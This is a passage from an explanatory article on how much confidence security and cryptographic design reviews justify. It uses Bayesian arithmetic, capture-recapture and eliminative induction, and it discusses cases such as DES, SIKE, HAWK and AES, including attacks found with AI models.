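A bad answer also doesn't prove that the objection is right, because the engineer who replies may be busy, annoyed, badly informed or forbidden to reveal the real reason. Suppose a company gives an evasive answer to 80% of true objections and 40% of false ones. If a reviewer thought an objection had a 30% chance of being true, an evasive answer should raise that to (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4), or about 46%, so the objection is still slightly more likely to be false than true.

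Under Assurance 2.0, failing to refute an objection leaves a claim unsupported but does not show that it is false. The reviewers should keep the objection open and ask for a better answer, or look for one themselves. For example, the audit of the source code showed that MIT was right about Voatz, which the engineers' three replies on Voatz's behalf in February had not done. Similarly, the NSA's refusal to explain its choice of Q does not prove that it kept d. Felten thinks it highly likely that the agency had a back door, but he bases that judgement on the Snowden documents as well as on the agency's silence.

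An older dispute involving the same two agencies shows that a bad answer can make a false objection look credible. In the 1970s the US government adopted a cipher from IBM as the Data Encryption Standard, after the NSA had suggested changes. Some of these changes affected the S-boxes, the tables that scramble the data. Officials didn't explain the new tables, and critics suspected that the NSA had weakened the cipher. Years later, academic researchers discovered a powerful method of attack called differential cryptanalysis and realised that the new tables protected against it, so the critics had been wrong about the S-boxes.

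The critics also complained, correctly, that the key was too short. Kostyuk and Landau cite an internal NSA history confirming that the agency pressed for a 56-bit key instead of the 64 bits IBM wanted. Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so losing eight bits made an exhaustive search 256 times easier. Felten found no technical justification for the shorter key. Anyone who judged the cipher by how openly the NSA answered its critics would have had to accept both objections or reject both, and so would have been wrong about one of them.

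## What it shows when a design survives review

Suppose the company has closed every objection to the signing service. Its customers may still ask how likely somebody is to find a way to single-handedly get an update signed. An empty list of objections could mean that the design is sound, but it could also mean that the reviewers lacked the right background or accepted a bad answer. There are three main ways to judge how much confidence an empty list justifies: calculating a probability, estimating how many flaws nobody has found, and counting the doubts that reviewers have removed.

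### Calculating the probability that a design is sound

Let p be the probability, before a review, that the design is sound, and let d be the chance that the review finds a flaw if there is one. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the design is sound after a clean review, meaning one that finds no flaw:

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

Suppose half of designs are sound (p = 0.5) and reviewers catch 60% of the flawed ones (d = 0.6). Out of 100 designs, the reviewers catch 30 of the 50 flawed ones, so 70 pass. Of those, 50 are sound, so a design that passes has a 50/70, or 71%, chance of being sound. If a second, independent team catches 60% of the 20 flawed designs that remain, 58 designs pass and the chance rises to 50/58, or 86%.

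Both inputs, p and d, are usually guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. If only one in ten designs of this kind is sound, a clean review raises confidence to just 22%. A company can estimate d by planting errors and counting how many its reviewers find. The journal reviewers who found less than a third of the errors planted for them would justify a d of about 0.3. With p at 0.5, one clean review from them gives a confidence of 59%.

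The calculation for the second team is also correct only if its mistakes are independent of the first team's. Suppose 15 of the 50 flawed designs have a flaw that reviewers of this kind never see, perhaps because none of them understands how the chip produces random numbers. The first team can still catch 30 flawed designs, but all 30 are among the other 35. A similar second team has only five flawed designs left that it could catch, and further teams have almost none.

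| Clean reviews | Confidence if the teams are independent | Confidence if they share the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 86% | 76% |
| 3 | 94% | 77% |
| 4 | 98% | 77% |

With the blind spot, no number of similar teams can raise confidence above 50/65, or 77%.

A review in which every objection has been closed is also weaker evidence that a design is sound than one that raised no objections, because the team may have accepted a bad answer, as NIST did with Dual EC. Suppose a team notices 60% of flaws but accepts bad answers to a quarter of those. The review then stops only 45% of flawed designs, and confidence that a surviving design is sound is 65% instead of 71%.

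### Estimating how many flaws nobody has found

Biologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. Engineers can use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many flaws a design has.

Suppose Carol and Dan review the signing service separately. Carol finds 12 flaws, Dan finds 10, and 6 of these are the same. Dan found half of the flaws on Carol's list, so he may have found about half of all the flaws there are. His 10 flaws then suggest a total of 20:

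12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together they have found 16 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 4 unseen.

This doesn't require guessing how good the reviewers or designers are. Software researchers have tested such estimates on inspections of documents whose defects they already knew. The estimates tended to be too low, sometimes far too low when only a few people had inspected the document.

The main reason is that similar people notice the same things. Suppose the service has 20 flaws in its approval software, which Carol and Dan both understand, and another 20 in its cryptography, which neither does. They could produce the same lists as before, and the estimate would still be 20, although the true number is 40. The method estimates how many flaws reviewers like these could find. The estimate would be too high if Carol concentrated on the server and Dan on the hardware keys, because their lists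 would hardly overlap.

The estimate is also fragile because the numbers are small. If Carol and Dan had 4 flaws in common instead of 6, the estimated total would be 30, with 12 unseen instead of 4. Somebody has to decide whether two differently worded objections describe the same flaw, so two doubtful matches could triple the estimated number of unseen flaws.

Capture-recapture is least useful at the end of a successful review. If neither Carol nor Dan finds anything, the formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0, which is undefined. It is more useful after an early round, when there are plenty of flaws, for deciding whether the design needs another round. Even then, it doesn't measure how serious the remaining flaws are. The four unseen flaws might be trivial, or one of them might let a single person sign an update.

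### Counting the doubts that reviewers have removed

In *Eliminative Induction* (2013), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose a measure of confidence that doesn't use probability. Like eliminative argumentation, eliminative induction bases confidence on the removal of doubts. If a team has identified n doubts and eliminated i of them, its confidence is "i out of n", written i|n. This is not a fraction, so 4|6 doesn't mean that the claim has a 67% chance of being true.

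Goodenough and colleagues give the example of a medical device's keypad. The claim is that nobody will misread the markings on the keys. The evidence is a review in which experts found no ambiguity and a log of trials in which users made no errors. They consider six doubts and treat four as eliminated: that the experts looked at an old version, that their review was deficient, that the log was inaccurate, and that there were too few trials. The other two are that the people in the trials, or the conditions they worked in, were unlike those in ordinary use. Nobody has dealt with these yet, so confidence in the claim is 4|6.

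This approach makes people explain why evidence matters, because a successful test doesn't count in a design's favor until someone names a doubt it removes.

One objection to this score is that it counts all doubts equally, though some matter more than others. The signing service's engineers could eliminate eleven doubts about time zones and file names and leave one about a dishonest administrator. Their score of 11|12 would look better than 4|6, but the remaining doubt could defeat the top claim. They could also raise the score by splitting one easy doubt into five. Goodenough and colleagues largely accept this objection, saying that the total is not very interesting and that people should look at the doubts that remain.

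The list may also be incomplete. In their wider argument about the keypad, Goodenough and colleagues include a separate doubt that the team may not have identified every relevant design error. Nobody can fully eliminate that doubt, so a perfect score means only that the team has dealt with every doubt it thought of and considered credible.

Because the methods have different faults, reporting only one figure would be a mistake. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that confidence in an assurance case can't be reduced to a single measurement. They would calculate probabilities only for a case whose logic is already sound, and mainly for less critical systems or for weighing the doubts that remain.

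### SIKE and the extra points

Cryptography is a good test of these methods because capable people spend years attacking the same published designs. SIKE, a way for two computers to agree on a secret key, was designed to resist quantum computers. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) recounts that it had reached the fourth round of NIST's competition when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it at full strength in 2022. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) puts the time needed at an hour on a laptop.

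Each computer in SIKE had a secret map from one elliptic curve to another. Finding such a map from the two curves alone still appears hard. But each computer also published what its map did to certain points on the curve, so that both could arrive at the same key. Castryck and Decru's attack used this extra information.

Cryptographers had been warned about this part of the design. In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that the extra points could reveal the key in altered versions of the scheme, and other researchers later extended the attack to more versions. None of these attacks worked on SIKE with the settings its designers had chosen.

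Petit's attack failed on SIKE's settings. This refuted the objection "Petit's attack breaks SIKE", but not the broader objection "The extra points may help an attacker". Reviewers should have left the broader objection open, because the failure of one known attack was only weak evidence that no better attack existed.

### HAWK and the missing symmetry

HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that resist quantum computers. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that HAWK disguised a highly structured lattice, a regular grid of points in a very high-dimensional space. The scheme's security depended on how hard it is to recognise that two lattices are the same shape seen in different ways.

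NIST advanced HAWK to the third round of its competition on May 14, 2026, after 18 months of evaluation. Less than eleven weeks later, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, which had by then survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview had found the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from one researcher who was not an expert on lattices. Anthropic had told HAWK's designers about the attack in June, and they withdrew HAWK the day after the attack was published, about 17 hours after the public announcement according to Qtonic Quantum (2026).

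Straznickas and Weis (2026) calculate in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the attack reduces the number of basic operations needed to recover a HAWK key from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ for one version and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for a stronger one. Nobody can perform that many operations, so the attack is still impractical against both versions. But the two researchers recovered a key from a smaller version, HAWK-256, in a few hours on a single server. The designers could have restored the lost security by roughly doubling the size of the keys, but that would have made HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

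The attack used a symmetry of the lattice, a way of moving the grid so that it lands exactly on itself. Reviewers had worried about symmetries for some time. In 2024 researchers found one that broke the assumption on which HAWK's security originally rested, and the designers reworded the assumption to allow for it. In May 2025, van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved in *HAWK* that anyone who knew a less obvious kind of symmetry could at least halve HAWK's "security bits", the exponent in figures such as 2¹⁵⁰. They stressed that their work did not affect HAWK's security, since nobody knew such a symmetry. Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, presented the result at a NIST conference that September. In 2026, Claude found the symmetry used in the attack.

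Looking back, van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing. Léo Ducas, another of the designers, said that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. An attack that lacks a single step is a reason to look for that step, though people tend to count a failed attack in a design's favour. Reviewers should record it as an open objection with a condition attached, such as "HAWK loses half its security bits if anybody finds a suitable symmetry."

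### What the three methods would have said about HAWK

Somebody who gave HAWK a 50% chance of being sound, and gave each round of review a 60% chance of finding a flaw, would have been 86% confident in it by May 2026. One failure doesn't prove that figure wrong, since about one in seven such designs should turn out to be flawed. But the figure depends on the rounds being independent, and they hardly were. The field has few specialists, and mostly the same ones took part in both rounds. The cryptographer Matthew Green argues in Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that too few people have studied the mathematical problems behind public-key cryptography, even the older ones, for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

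Looking at the remaining doubts would have worked better. A message in the discussion of NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes the agency's report as saying that a primary challenge for HAWK and another candidate, SQIsign, would be to better understand their "relatively novel security assumptions". So HAWK had survived review with objections still open, and the most important of them was the right one to worry about.

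This warning looks more decisive in hindsight than it was. SQIsign received the same one and was still in the competition in October 2026, according to NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures*. In June 2025, Chevignard and Mureau (2025) reported on a fast method for solving some versions of HAWK's underlying problem, but it did not threaten HAWK. An open doubt is a reason to investigate and to delay relying on a design. NIST was doing both, since it expected the third round to last about two more years.

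Capture-recapture could not have helped before July, because nobody had found a successful attack to count. A preprint dated July 17 then described a weaker attack on HAWK by a different mathematical route, and a researcher later attributed it to OpenAI's model GPT-5.6. A person also reached results similar to Claude's later that week. When several searchers succeed at about the same time, the logic of capture-recapture suggests that the weakness was probably within reach of many others and that Anthropic's result was probably not just luck.

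### Why AES gives more reason for confidence

Nobody has found a practical way to break the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) since NIST adopted it in 2001. This record is more informative than a lack of reported breaks alone, because cryptographers have been measuring how far their attacks fall short.

AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, ten of them for the shortest key. Cryptographers practise attacks on versions with fewer rounds. In 2013 the best attack on a seven-round version took about 2⁹⁹ steps. In 2026 Claude cut this to between 2⁸⁹ and 2⁹¹, but the attacker would still have to get the victim to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice. In a variant of the attack that balances time against the number of messages, the figure fell only from 2⁹⁹ to about 2⁹⁶. Thirteen years of work and a powerful AI model made modest progress against a version with three fewer rounds than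 the one people use.

These partial successes work much like planted errors. They show that the people attacking AES are skilled and trying hard, so their failure to break all ten rounds is stronger evidence that the cipher is secure. The extra rounds also protect users from attacks nobody has thought of yet. HAWK's designers left less margin for unexpected attacks because they deliberately pushed for maximum efficiency, and Ducas said they went "one step too far".

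A margin can shrink quickly, though, if few people have tested it. LEA, a cipher for small, low-powered devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on 13 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Anthropic reports a preliminary attack by Claude on 13 rounds that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer. The attack doesn't reach the other eleven rounds, so the full cipher is not broken, but anyone who judged its safety by the older attack would have been far too confident.

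AES is also a favourable example, because people cite it for having lasted. Its success is weak evidence about designs like HAWK. Green points out that the designers of a cipher like AES can make it as messy as they like. Public-key cryptography, however, needs a neat mathematical structure with a secret shortcut, and attackers can exploit that structure.

### When to stop reviewing

Reviewers can always think of another doubt, so they need a rule for stopping. Bloomfield and Rushby would stop once they are confident that no remaining credible doubt could change the decision. This rule saves a team from chasing far-fetched doubts, but it relies on people's judgement of what is credible.

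Both people and AI systems can get that judgement wrong. When several copies of Claude worked on HAWK, one rejected the decisive idea as infeasible before another made it work. When Anthropic asked Claude to attack AES, Claude at first found nothing and said there was "nothing easy to find" in such a well-studied cipher. It made progress only after a researcher repeatedly told it to keep looking for something new. A reviewer who is sure that a design is sound will search less thoroughly, so their clean report deserves less weight.

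A company can also compare the cost of another review with the loss it would probably prevent. Suppose that each review costs $50,000 and that an undiscovered flaw would cost $1 million. With p at 0.5 and d at 0.6 as before, and independent teams, the benefits are:

| Review | Chance that it finds a flaw, if all earlier reviews were clean | Expected loss avoided |
|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | $300,000 |
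| Second | 17% | $171,000 |
| Third | 8% | $83,000 |
| Fourth | 4% | $36,000 |

If the teams don't share the blind spot described earlier, the company should pay for three reviews and skip the fourth. If they do share it, the second review has only a 6% chance of finding anything and the third less than 1%, so the company should stop after two. It would then have learned only that another review of the same kind isn't worth paying for, and the design would still have a 24% chance of being flawed. The next $50,000 would be better spent on somebody who understands random-number generators.

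When a review ends, the reviewers should leave a record that others can use. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a "sentencing statement", in which the evaluators describe how they understand the system and its problems, assess the case and give their decision. It would also help to list the kinds of attack nobody tried, so that a later team could start with those and wouldn't have to guess what "passed" meant.

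### When stronger reviewers should reopen a closed review

A design is worth reviewing again when it changes, and also when reviewers improve. Attackers may have the same new tools as reviewers, which would make even an unchanged design riskier. Suppose a design has a 14% chance of being flawed, and attackers' chance of finding a flaw if there is one rises from 5% to 50%. The chance that they find a flaw to exploit then rises from 0.7% to 7%.

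The price of the HAWK attack gives a rough idea of when reopening a review is worthwhile. If a $100,000 search has a 7% chance of finding a flaw before attackers do, it pays for itself when the flaw would cost more than about $1.4 million. A flaw in a service that can send software to a million computers would easily cost that much, though one in a small internal tool probably wouldn't.

Designs that few people have examined should be the first to break. When researchers tested AI models on older cryptographic proposals, two Claude models could recover the key of SpoC, a complete encryption design, after two queries. Another model found an error in the published security proof of a scheme called KINDI and produced a working attack. Neither scheme had become a standard. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* predicts similar breaks for secret ciphers in industrial equipment and other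 products that are unbroken mainly because nobody capable has examined them.

Designs with a recorded near miss also deserve priority. When an earlier report describes an attack that would work if somebody could do X, the company can ask a new model to do X, which is much easier to define than "find a flaw".

Reopening many reviews at once would create a backlog of results to check. Anyone could confirm the HAWK attack by running the code to see that it recovered a key. Claude found its improved attack on AES in about a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. Green warns that models are even better at producing results that only look real. After the HAWK announcement, the cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen proposed that every AI-assisted attack should come with either a computer-checkable proof or a demonstration on a smaller version of the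 target. This is a sensible requirement for a team with limited time, although an expert still has to check that a proof is about the right statement.

Some organisations routinely reopen old decisions, as NIST does through a board that reviews its cryptographic publications. In November 2024 the board announced a review of a 2009 recommendation on digital signatures, and NIST (2025) withdrew the document the following July after receiving one public comment. Eight months is reasonable for withdrawing an outdated document but too slow for responding to a serious new attack, so an organisation also needs a way to start an urgent review.

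In December 2026, AI results began to change plans for cryptography that people already use. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed on December 5 that unreleased models had found cryptographic weaknesses. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's new quantum-resistant standards were unaffected. They did not say which algorithms were affected or what an attack would cost, so outsiders can't judge the objection. But both companies plan to move their own systems to the new standards years earlier than they had intended, which suggests they don't consider the weaknesses trivial.

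The Hacker News' *Claude AI Finds Quantum Attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA Math* (2026) describes a theoretical attack on the kind of lattice that two of the newer standards use, though the standards themselves remain secure against it. For now, the makers of Chrome and Firefox recommend that websites agree on keys with an older method and a new one together, so that if review missed a flaw in either one, an attacker would still have to break the other. If each had a 5% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400.
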